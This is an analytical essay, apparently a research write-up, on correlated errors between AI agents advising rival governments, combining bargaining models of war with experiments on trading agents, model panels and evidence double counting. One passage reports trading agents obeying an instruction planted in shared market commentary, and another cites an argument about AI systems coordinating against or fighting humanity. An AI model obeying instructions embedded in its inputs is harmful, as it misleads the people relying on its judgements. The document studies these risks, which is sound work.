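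A shared model might exaggerate that advantage, so that both agents put A's chance of winning at 0.65 if A strikes first and 0.40 if B does. A then expects 65 − 10 = 55 from attacking, B expects 60 − 10 = 50, and neither will accept a smaller share. These minimums add up to more than the 100 available, so no division satisfies both sides, although the agents agree about every number. Whatever terms they sign, at least one side expects to gain by breaking them. Slantchev treats this as a commitment problem. Each side might sincerely want to promise that it won't attack, but no authority above the two states can enforce the promise.

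In the formula for the gap, a first-strike advantage has the same effect as each agent overrating its own side by half the advantage, because each assumes that its own side will attack first. The shared belief in an advantage of 0.25 is therefore equivalent to each agent overrating its own side by 0.125, even though neither is biased towards its own side. With the usual errors about strength, which have a spread of 0.15, increasing the correlation between the agents' errors from zero to 0.8 raises the chance of deadlock from about 59% to 70%. If both agents instead believed the true advantage of 0.10, the same increase would lower the chance from about 32% to 15%.

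Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short online lesson, notes that first-strike advantages rarely exceed the costs of war, so preemptive wars are probably uncommon. But rivals act on the advantage they believe exists, which can exceed the costs even when the real advantage does not. The threshold is also lower in small conflicts. If a cyberattack would cost each side only 2 out of 100, a believed advantage of more than 0.04 is enough.

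Some first-strike advantages are real, as in Slantchev's example of the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1949 to the mid-1960s, when neither side could be sure that its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Submarines that could survive such an attack later removed much of the danger. If opposing agents both relied on older writing about nuclear strategy, both could apply its lessons where they no longer hold.

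The general staffs of 1914 are the standard human example of a shared mistaken estimate. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that faith in attack had spread through Europe before the First World War and was a principal cause of it, because it created or magnified the dangers that made the crisis of July 1914 uncontrollable. According to Game Theory 101's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of World War I*, everyone preferred peace to war, but nobody was willing to wait for someone else to attack first. Historians have doubted parts of this account. Some offensive plans had other reasons behind them. Russia, for example, had promised France an early attack on Germany. Scott Sagan's 1986 article, included alongside Van Evera's in a Belfer Center collection, stressed the role of alliances. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had also warned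 privately of a long and exhausting war, which is hard to reconcile with confidence in a quick victory. If the doubters are right, the general staffs' plans were more alike than their beliefs.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an argument that similar agents would avoid this trap. An agent facing a close copy of itself may expect the copy to make the same choice, and so decide not to attack because the copy would attack too. In the example above, neither side would then expect to strike first. If A's chance of winning in a simultaneous attack were midway between the two beliefs, at 0.525, A would accept 42.5 or more, B would concede up to 62.5, and they could settle. But the agents would have to reason this way in practice, and Chupilkin's attack-or-wait games show little sign that they do.

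### Both exaggerate a coming shift in power

Rivals can also share a mistaken estimate of the future. In Slantchev's two-period extension of the bargaining model, the sides divide the good today and again tomorrow, when A will be weaker. If they fight today, the winner keeps the whole good in both periods.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 today and will really fall to 0.60, with costs of 10 each. Fighting now is worth 2 × 75 − 10 = 140 to A and 2 × 25 − 10 = 40 to B. If they stay at peace, B will concede at most 60 + 10 = 70 tomorrow, because it would rather fight than concede more. B will accept peace today only if it keeps at least 40 over the two periods. If it concedes 70 tomorrow, it keeps 30, so it can offer A up to 90 today. Peace can therefore be worth up to 160 to A, more than the 140 from fighting, so a deal is possible.

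Now suppose the shared model exaggerates the shift, so that both agents expect A's chance to fall to 0.25. B can then credibly promise A at most 25 + 10 = 35 for tomorrow. Even if B gives up the whole good today, which is worth 100, peace is worth at most 135 to A, so A attacks today. B might sincerely want to offer more, but both sides know that B would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

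Slantchev points out that A attacks because it expects the later peace to be so bad, not because it fears being attacked later. An assurance that B has no plans for war would therefore not help, but a more accurate forecast of the shift would. Rivals in a technology race might be especially prone to this mistake, since both would be forecasting how much a new system will change the balance before anyone has used it in a fight. Two agents built on the same model would have learned from the same predictions.

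This error is harder to discover through fighting than an error about present strength, because battles show how strong the sides are now but not how strong they would have been after several more years of peace.

### An experiment with trading agents

The nearest experiment to a dispute between rivals with a known shared error is a set of simulated financial markets in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). Ross, So and colleagues set the asset's true value themselves, so they can measure how far the agents' shared behaviour pushes the price away from it.

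They divide each agent's trades into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and a residual, which covers everything else. If the asset is worth 120 dollars and trades at 100, the corrective part is buying because of that 20-dollar gap. The residual might come from a reaction to a recent trend, or from a story in the news. Residuals that are unrelated across agents cancel out in a large group. If they have an average correlation *ρ* and each has variance *σ*², the variance of the average over *N* agents is:

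(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first term shrinks as agents join. The second doesn't depend on *N* at all, and Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor.

To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, varying the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the residuals of all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability had more strongly correlated residuals, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with ratings from people who compared chatbots' answers. Capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs when the researchers used the test, and 47% when they used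 the ratings. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

The residual variance of a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of a little under 0.5. The table shows the formula's results for these values alongside those for models whose residuals are unrelated.

| Models averaged | Variance if unrelated | Variance with the measured floor |
|---|---|---|
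| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Averaging eight models instead of one removes nearly all of the variance that averaging can remove, and adding another 92 makes almost no difference. A government that averaged a hundred agents' estimates of relative strength would face the same limit.

Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent observations, and the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The residual also includes any reaction to analysts' views or recent trends, which the paper acknowledges may be well reasoned, so a residual is not necessarily an error. Two capable models that respond sensibly to the same analyst's note would have correlated residuals without either being wrong.

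In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues ran a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds, then fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, which buy and sell at random, and the agents saw a slightly noisy signal of the asset's value. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of language-model traders rose. The agents' similarity did no harm here because the signal they all followed was accurate.

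The differences between the models came mainly from how strongly they traded on the gap. With no noise traders left, the price was off by about 1.3 on average with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that scored higher on the capability tests left larger price errors, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

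The third experiment gave every agent the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the commentary was a mix of ordinary remarks, and the models still tracked the value better than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight remarks claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. The average pricing error then rose steeply with the share of language-model traders. In markets with no noise traders, it reached five to seven times the baseline, which is much worse than a market of random traders would have done.

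With the ordinary commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The share fell because an agent that believes the misleading commentary takes a signal of 120 to be 25 to 30% too high, values the asset at only about 92 to 96, and sells at 100 when it should buy.

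The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment measures both how readily models follow text in their inputs and how their reasoning goes wrong. A model with quite different training might have followed the same instruction. The result is good evidence that agents with a common source of bad information make the same costly mistake, but weaker evidence that a common foundation model causes it.

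### How far a market resembles a conflict

In both settings, agents act on estimates of something they can't observe directly, and a shared error affects the outcome, but the outcome depends on the estimates in different ways. A price reflects the sum of everyone's trades, so an error that all the traders share distorts it, whereas an error that two rivals share cancels out of the gap between their estimates. The mispriced market is therefore closest to a settlement on the wrong terms, and the experiment provides little evidence about the chance of a fight.

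The traders also weren't in a dispute over a single good, where one side's loss is the other's gain, and their market had no counterpart to a first strike or the costs of war. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same pattern appears outside simulated markets.

Their appendix describes a situation with opposing sides but does not test it in an experiment. Hospitals might use agents to claim as much as possible from insurers, while insurers use agents to reject as many claims as possible. Correlated habits within each side would then raise claims across all the hospitals and refusals across all the insurers. The models' shared errors would do harm because they point in opposite directions, as self-favouring errors do between rivals.

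A closer parallel to the misleading commentary is a false public report in a conflict. Either side, or a third country, could plant one, and both governments' agents may read it. If it exaggerates A's missile defences, both agents overrate A and the settlement moves in A's favour. If it says that whoever attacks first will win, both agents may conclude that waiting is too dangerous. A government might plant the second kind of report to frighten its rival into concessions and then find that its own agent believed it.

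Markets also have better safeguards than states in a crisis. Hammond and colleagues note that exchanges can halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply, which gives people time to find out what has gone wrong. In a crisis between two states, nobody has the authority to stop both.

### Failures that no single test would show

Hammond and colleagues discuss correlated failures more generally. They attribute the reliance on a few similar models to the cost of creating the best ones, and warn that agents built on them would share security weaknesses, biases and ways of failing. They add that overlapping training data and training on other models' output could make this worse.

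It also warns that developers mostly test their systems one at a time. An agent that is safe enough alone may not be safe among other agents with the same fault, and small faults can add up. In the first-strike example, if only A's agent believes in the exaggerated advantage, A demands at least 55 and B, using the true figures, will concede at most 55, so they can settle only at 55. If only B's agent believes in it, both sides will accept any division that gives A between 45 and 50. Settlement is impossible only when both agents make the mistake. A developer who tested either agent against an accurate opponent would see it bargain hard but still reach a deal.

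Such a failure doesn't fit the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, which Hammond and colleagues consider too simple for groups of agents. Nobody misused the agents in the example. Each made a reasonable decision based on its estimate, and neither malfunctioned in a way that would show up in its own records.

The report recommends four measures against correlated failures: using a variety of agents and underlying models, watching for correlated behaviour, introducing new systems and updates gradually, and doing more research into what makes agents behave alike. These measures are meant for networks of agents in general, and they work less well between rivals. A gradual update, for example, limits the damage if the new version has a fault. But if the update corrects an error about relative strength and reaches B's agent months before A's, B will know that the existing settlement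 is too generous to A, while A will think B is bluffing.

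## Does it help if rival developers use different models?

Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models as one measure against correlated failures. If two rivals' agents run on models that make different errors, they are less likely to share a blind spot. But different errors also put their estimates further apart, which makes a settlement harder to find. Whether rivals should want different models depends on how large each effect is and how much the available models actually differ.

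### How separate the suppliers are

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Two of their three institutions belong to the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that the team built it on an early version of Llama. Llama models are open-weight, meaning that their American developer, Meta, publishes the parameters for anyone to download and modify. The researchers planned to explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning and command decisions. Meta called any PLA use of Llama unauthorised, but it has few ways to stop people using a model they have already downloaded.

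Three days after the Reuters story, Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) announced a version of Llama 3 for American military and intelligence staff, fine-tuned on material that included military doctrine and the law of war. In its example, a planner asks the model how an adversary might attack an American base. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that officials were already trying the model on classified networks for work such as combat planning.

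Most military uses of Llama have little to do with judging relative strength. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting it to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and Lockheed Martin says more than 40,000 of its employees use a data-processing tool that includes it. ChatBIT and Defense Llama are closer to that purpose, but there is no public evidence that either has estimated who would win a war. Reuters could not establish whether ChatBIT had entered service.

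The two tools also start from different generations of Llama, so they are not strictly shared-base agents, but they probably still have a lot in common. ChatBIT's developers added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta executive called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the pretraining text. If so, most of ChatBIT's general information about armies and weapons probably came from Meta. Each side added its own country's military material, which is more likely to favour that country.

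Commercial rivals also use one another's models. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks* (2025) cites an investor's account of a technical paper in which DeepSeek acknowledged training some of its models alongside Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One of those models is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the small model that was very overconfident in the debate experiments.

Rivals may also learn from models whose parameters they can't download. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). A year later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). These accusations come from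 competitors, and American developers face similar complaints about their own training data, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Better evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, published in The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The records describe Chinese firms and universities using OpenAI's models and other American tools to produce training data for Qwen and other Chinese systems.

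It is less clear whether distillation passes on mistakes about military strength. Anthropic says the three companies concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. A model that learns to write software from Claude's answers may pick up little of how Claude assesses air power. But Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as a reward in training. A model trained this way learns Claude's standards for a good answer, which could include how confident it should sound.

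### Will future systems be more alike?

There are economic reasons to expect the most advanced systems to resemble one another. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one will run many copies and fine-tune them for new tasks. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license a system than to train their own. A government that refuses to depend on a rival's system would probably still copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to help build new ones, and the new systems may inherit some of their traits.

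Some experiments also suggest a technical reason, since neural networks trained separately on the same task make more similar predictions as they grow past a certain size. Those experiments mostly varied the sample of training data and the networks' starting values, so they are weak evidence about companies that choose different training text and post-training.

The economic argument explains why systems might share a design and much of their pretraining, but they could still differ in fine-tuning. One reply is that fine-tuning a very general system mostly directs it to a task without changing its deeper traits. That may be true of its goals, but it is less convincing for its judgements of relative strength, because a ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own doctrine changes what the model has learned about war.

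Even very similar AI systems can fail to reach a bargain. People are built much alike and still fight, and two identical agents can be in conflict if each wants the disputed good for its own side. AI systems may be far more alike than people are, but this would not remove private information, first-strike advantages or each agent's tendency to overrate the side it serves.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, reaches a more worrying conclusion about sides that think differently. He uses Fearon's bargaining model to argue that AI systems and humanity would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them, because such a war would have no precedent and nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. He argues that AI systems and humans may analyse the same data in very different ways, so they may not reach similar estimates, as they might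 if the question were hard for both in the same way. He therefore suggests designing AI systems to reason more like people.

The argument applies with less force to rivals with different models, since two language models trained on much the same public text are far more alike than a language model and a person. His reasons for thinking that strength would be hard to judge apply better. If a war between two states depended on untested AI systems, both estimates would have larger errors, and the gap between them would be larger too. If the spread of each agent's error doubled from 0.15 to 0.30, two agents with an error correlation of 0.8 and combined costs of 0.20 would fail to find a deal roughly 15% of the time, up from 2%.

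Goldstein also thinks similarity helps enemies limit a war once it has started. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are choices that people settle on without talking because they stand out. For example, people who win a prize if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. Similarly, two armies may both stop at a coastline.

In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to limit it too. Two agents built on the same model may find the same stopping point obvious more often than agents built on different models, though Chupilkin's games give little reason to count on this.

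Goldstein recommends a wide range of architectures because it would make it harder for AI systems to coordinate against humanity. But when AI agents advise two opposing governments, the same variety makes it harder for the agents to agree on the odds.

### The effect of variety on accuracy and agreement

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula linking accuracy and agreement to explain why averaging different models' forecasts helps. The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. With two forecasts, the amount subtracted is a quarter of the squared difference between them.

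Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.50, A's agent estimates it at 0.75 and B's agent estimates it at 0.45. The squared errors are 0.0625 and 0.0025, which average 0.0325. Averaging the two estimates gives 0.60, with a squared error of 0.01. The improvement of 0.0225 is a quarter of the squared gap between the estimates (0.30²). A single analyst with both estimates would benefit from this disagreement. But if A and B each relied on their own agent's estimate and their combined costs were 0.20, no division would satisfy them both, because the gap between their estimates is larger than those costs.

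Now suppose that each side averages the estimates of five models of its own. Each model's error has a spread of 0.15, no model favours the side it works for, and the errors of any two of the ten models have a correlation of *r*. Ross and colleagues' formula for averages gives the variance of each side's error, and the shared part of the errors cancels out of the gap:

variance of each side's error = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/5 + *r*]

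variance of the estimate gap = 2*s*²(1 − *r*)/5

The table compares ten similar models with ten more varied ones. The last column assumes, as before, that each side's costs are 0.10 and that the sides evenly split the range they see.

| Error correlation | Spread of each side's error | Spread of the gap | No acceptable settlement, combined costs 0.20 | No acceptable settlement, combined costs 0.04 | Settlement outside the true range, combined costs 0.20 |
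|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | under 1% | 17% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | under 1% | 31% | 27% |

More variety in the models makes both sides' estimates more accurate but doubles the spread of the gap between those estimates. When the combined costs are 0.20, the wider gap hardly matters, because averaging five models keeps it small. The two sides still almost always settle, and far fewer settlements would give one side a reason to fight if it learned the truth. When the combined costs are only 0.04, variety nearly doubles the chance of deadlock. It also does little to improve the terms, because the true range is so narrow that more than 80% of midpoints miss it with or without the added variety.

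A correlation of 0.3 is probably too optimistic for today's models. Estimates from the forecasting, estimation and trading experiments mostly fall between 0.45 and 0.65. At a correlation of 0.5, each side's error would have a spread of 0.12, and the gap would have a spread of 0.07.

Averaging also does not reduce an error that every member of a panel makes in its own side's favour. If all ten models overrated the side they served by 0.14, as copies of one model did at the start of the debates, the average gap would be 0.28 however many models each side consulted. With combined costs of 0.20, the two sides would fail to reach a deal 97% of the time if the correlation between models' errors were 0.8, and 84% of the time if it were 0.3. The more varied panels would do slightly better only because their remaining errors would sometimes bring the two estimates closer together by chance.

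### Variety within one side's panel and between the two sides

The single correlation *r* combines two kinds of similarity. Let *w* be the correlation between two models on the same side's panel, and *b* the correlation between a model on A's panel and a model on B's. With *n* models on each panel:

variance of each side's error = *s*²[(1 − *w*)/*n* + *w*]

variance of the estimate gap = 2*s*²[(1 − *w*)/*n* + *w* − *b*]

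Each side's accuracy depends on *w*, the similarity within its own panel, and not on *b*, the similarity between the two panels. If both sides make their own panels more varied while *b* stays the same, their estimates become more accurate and move closer together. Lowering *b* while *w* stays the same widens the gap between the estimates without making either side more accurate. The trade-off in the first table arises because *w* and *b* fell together.

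The next table compares four arrangements, each with five models to a side and combined costs of 0.20.

| Arrangement | *w* | *b* | Spread of each side's error | Spread of the gap | No acceptable settlement | Settlement outside the true range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides use similar models from one family | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | under 1% | 46% |
| Each side uses one family, and the families differ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 10% | 34% |
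| Each side has its own varied panel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | under 1% | 27% |
| Both sides use the same varied panel | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.03 | under 1% | 31% |

The second row is probably what most people imagine when they think of rivals using different models, such as an American developer using American models and a Chinese developer using Chinese ones. This arrangement is the most likely of the four to end in deadlock, and each side's estimate is no more accurate than if both sides used the same model family. The settlements they do reach are somewhat better, because the midpoint between two different estimates cancels some of the errors in both.

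In the last row, each side runs the same five models separately. The calculation uses 0.91, the figure Fortuna and Bertalanič measured, as the error correlation between two runs of one model. The average correlation between the two panels is then 0.42. The two estimates are very close together, and each is as accurate as in the third row. Slightly more of the settlements fall outside the true range than in the third row, because the two sides use five models in total instead of ten.

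A shared panel of this kind would not need a joint institution to run it. If the models were open-weight, each government could run all of them on its own computers and add its own secret files without showing the other side its questions. ChatBIT shows that rivals can get such models whether or not the developer approves. Closed models would be harder to include. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China.

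The panel would remove only the part of the gap that comes from the models. If each side's secret files added an unrelated error with a spread of 0.07, the gap's spread would rise from 0.03 to about 0.10. Each side might also suspect that a model from the other's country had been slanted. Including models from both countries would help, because slants of equal size in opposite directions cancel in the average. Both sides would also have to ask the models the same neutrally worded question. If each asked whether its own side would win, any bias towards answering yes would widen the gap again.

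Even without an agreement, it helps to know which model the other side uses. If A knows that B's agent runs on a particular open-weight model, A can give that model the public facts and see roughly what it estimates. If the model overrates B, A can tell that some of B's confidence comes from the model, not from hidden forces. If A also has no reason to think its own model is better, it should move its estimate towards B's. B can do the same. Disagreement between two known models is therefore easier to remove than disagreement over secret information, although agents that trust their own answers too much may not move far enough.

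A government would also have a reason to vary its own panel whatever its rival did, because this makes its estimates more accurate. It has no similar reason to make its panel different from its rival's.

### Whether a different developer means different errors

These calculations assume a known correlation between two suppliers' models. In practice, whether the models come from different companies is a poor guide to that correlation. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only a few percentage points, and Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider made no significant difference among trading agents.

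Aitchison and colleagues tested which models add something new to a panel of forecasters. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, all settled between May and July 2025, such as whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum. Four of the forecasters were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that they had trained further on other forecasting questions. They gathered background information on each question beforehand and put it into fixed prompts, so differences between forecasts probably come mostly from the models.

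Each model made three forecasts per question. The researchers then scored every possible team of five forecasts with no more than three from one model, 101 teams in all. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

To see how much each model mattered, the researchers removed it and looked for the best team without it. The best team did about 1.7 points worse without Grok 4 and about 0.6 points worse without the fine-tuned model. It did less than 0.1 points worse without GPT-5 or Gemini, because another model could easily take the missing one's place. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like the others'.

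GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi made similar forecasts, although they come from three competing companies in two rival countries. The fine-tuned model's forecasts differed from GPT-5's, although its base model also came from OpenAI. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini improved the score by at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while giving the fine-tuned model a large share of a mix improved it by about 2.7 points.

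Aitchison and colleagues measured the distance between two models' forecasts, not the correlation between their errors. For a panel, this leaves some doubt about whether the models share errors, because they may agree when both are right. For rivals, the distance is close to the quantity that matters, since the estimate gap is a difference between forecasts. If one government had used GPT-5 and its rival Kimi, their estimates would probably have been similar. If either had switched to Grok 4, its estimates would probably have moved away from the other's. Because its forecasts differ, Grok 4 is valuable on a panel but riskier when only one side uses it.

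The study is small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. They consider the order in which the models contributed more reliable than the exact number of points. Their suggestion that Grok 4 differs because of its pretraining is a guess. They did not test gpt-oss-120b without the extra training, so it isn't clear how much of its difference came from that training. If most of it did, two rivals that fine-tuned copies of one base model could also end up with models that differ from each other. ChatBIT and Defense Llama may have diverged in this way from the Llama models they started with.

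Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested a much larger group of 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They examined two opposite worries about using models to make decisions about people. One is that all the models behave alike, so a person rejected by one is rejected by all. The other is that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one is used. The results fell between the two. The models were noticeably similar, but it was rare for all of them to reject the same person.

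If that pattern held for judgements of strength, a wide panel would usually contain at least one model that did not make the shared mistake. Averaging could still hide that model's estimate, because one differing model out of five moves the average by only a fifth of its difference from the others. Gorecki and Hardt also found that changing the prompt made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied, which fits the small effect of instructions that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

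Developers could provide more varied models than they currently do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but notes that ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. A company gains little by selling a model that is as accurate as its competitors' but wrong about different things, unless its customers combine models.

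Combining models can help even when none of them is the best available. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker forecasters did at least as well as the strongest one when the researchers used past forecasts to weight the two. Adding more models did not consistently help. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pair may have done well partly by luck, and a government would have to choose its pair before knowing the outcome. Even so, a country without access to the leading models might get comparable forecasts from two weaker ones, and the gains remained when the researchers allowed only open-weight models.

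Before estimating the odds, an agent has to think of the ways a war could go, and different models may be more alike at this step than one would guess from their estimates. In research on the "Artificial Hivemind" described by the Allen School (2026) at the University of Washington, different language models often gave similar answers to the same open-ended prompt, such as a request for a metaphor about time. If every model on a panel thought of the same few scenarios, averaging their estimates would not account for a scenario they had all missed.

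A government that wants a varied panel therefore has to compare models on the kind of question it will ask them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions the researcher compares and on how independence is defined. Models that make different mistakes in mathematics may make the same ones about logistics. The government should also compare how far each model overrates the side it serves, because models differed widely on this in the debates and averaging a panel's estimates can't remove the bias.

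## Can agents notice and correct an error they share?

When two rivals' agents agree about who would win, each side may take the other's estimate as confirmation of its own. That is reasonable if the agents' errors are unrelated. But if both agents are repeating what the same foundation model learned in training, the second estimate adds little, and a side that treats it as independent evidence becomes too confident.

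### How much a matching estimate is worth

Suppose that, based on the public facts, A's new missile has a 50% chance of working, and that each side's agent is right about such questions 70% of the time. A's agent concludes that the missile works, so A should be 70% sure. A then learns that B's agent has reached the same conclusion.

If the two agents' errors are unrelated, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they agree, the chance that the missile works is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. But if B's agent always gives the same answer as A's, it would have agreed whether or not the missile worked, so A should stay at 70%.

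Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses the same numbers to prove that nobody can tell the two cases apart from the answers alone. Any single figure A chooses will be at least 7 points off in one of the cases. Most pairs of agents fall between the two. If B's agent repeats A's answer half the time and otherwise makes unrelated errors, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and two matching answers justify about 75% confidence.

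Suppose A wins with probability 0.9 if the missile works and 0.3 if it doesn't. A side that is 84% sure the missile works puts A's chance of winning at 0.81, and one that is 70% sure puts it at 0.72. If each side treats the other's agreement as independent evidence, both overestimate A's chance by the same amount, settle on terms too generous to A, and see no reason to check. This false confidence is more dangerous when the agents agree that striking first would benefit them.

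Bara also measured the effect with a small language model that read short memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. He combined the model's reports as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. When he allowed for the shared memo, this rate stayed at 85% or more. Part of the remaining shortfall came from mistakes that the model repeated across readings, which had a correlation of about 0.72.

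Similar wording was a poor guide to whether reports shared a source. When Bara grouped reports by how alike they sounded, changing the reports' presentation changed the number of groups by about 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by 0.04. So two governments can't tell whether their agents' agreement has a common cause by checking whether the agents argue alike.

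Leading models from different companies have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with a reference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so averaging the three reduces error about as much as averaging 1.4 independent judges. For two rivals' agents with that correlation, the equivalent would be about 1.3. These equivalents don't measure how often a majority is right.

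Some models can correctly discount correlated reports if told how strongly the reports are correlated. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave four commercial models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, three matching reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent ones, and at 0.6 they are worth 1.3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly those weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted them as 2.6 and 2.2.

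Instructing the models to count each source once didn't reliably fix this. It helped Haiku when the reports from one source were identical. But when the reports were independent, it took Opus and Sol from nearly perfect answers to answers that were typically about 21 points off. Ignoring a like-minded rival can therefore be as much of a mistake as counting it in full, and in a real dispute nobody tells the agents how correlated their estimates are.

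### Putting one's own model in the rival's place

An agent that knows its rival runs on the same model can ask a fresh copy to work for the other side. Suppose the copy working for A gives A a 70% chance of winning and the copy working for B gives B a 55% chance, for a total of 125%. If both copies had only the public facts, private information can't explain the extra 25 points, so nearly all of them must come from each copy favoring the side it was working for.

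A's agent can then average the two estimates of A's chance, 0.70 and 0.45, to get 0.575, and adjust the result for whatever A's secret files add. With *p* for A's true chance, *m* for the common error, and *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> for the self-favouring errors, as before, the average is:

*p* + *m* + (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)/2

The self-favouring errors cancel if they are equal, but the shared error *m* remains. An agent can discover this way that it overrates whichever side it serves, but not that its model overrates A's tanks, because both copies overrate them.

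An argument by the economist Robin Hanson makes this reason to correct more precise. A prior is what an agent believes before it sees the evidence in a particular dispute. The usual models of rational belief treat everyone's priors as given, so they can't describe what an agent thinks about where its prior came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds a "pre-prior", a belief about how the priors themselves arose, and requires the two to be consistent. An agent that meets this requirement must believe that its prior would have been different only if the chances of the events themselves had been different. Agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must then have the same priors.

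Hanson argues that an agent has no basis for trusting its own prior over other people's unless the process that produced that prior was substantially better at tracking the truth. Two copies of one model that serve opposing governments, A and B, can't claim this about each other. If B's government had started up A's agent, the agent would have leaned towards B, even though nothing about either army would have been different. Its lean towards A therefore carries no information about who would win. Rivals with different models may have grounds to disagree, since each may believe that its own developer trained the better one. They could partly settle that disagreement about training by comparing the two models' track records.

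Not everyone accepts the requirement. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay, describes it as treating the details of one's own creation like evidence, and calls the paper interesting but not clearly right. The argument has also had little scrutiny. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson reports that the paper was rejected eight times before publication and cited 17 times in the following twelve years. One could object that every agent starts from beliefs it didn't choose, and that learning an imperfect process produced them doesn't tell the agent what to believe instead. That objection is weaker for two copies, because the copy working for the other side supplies a specific alternative.

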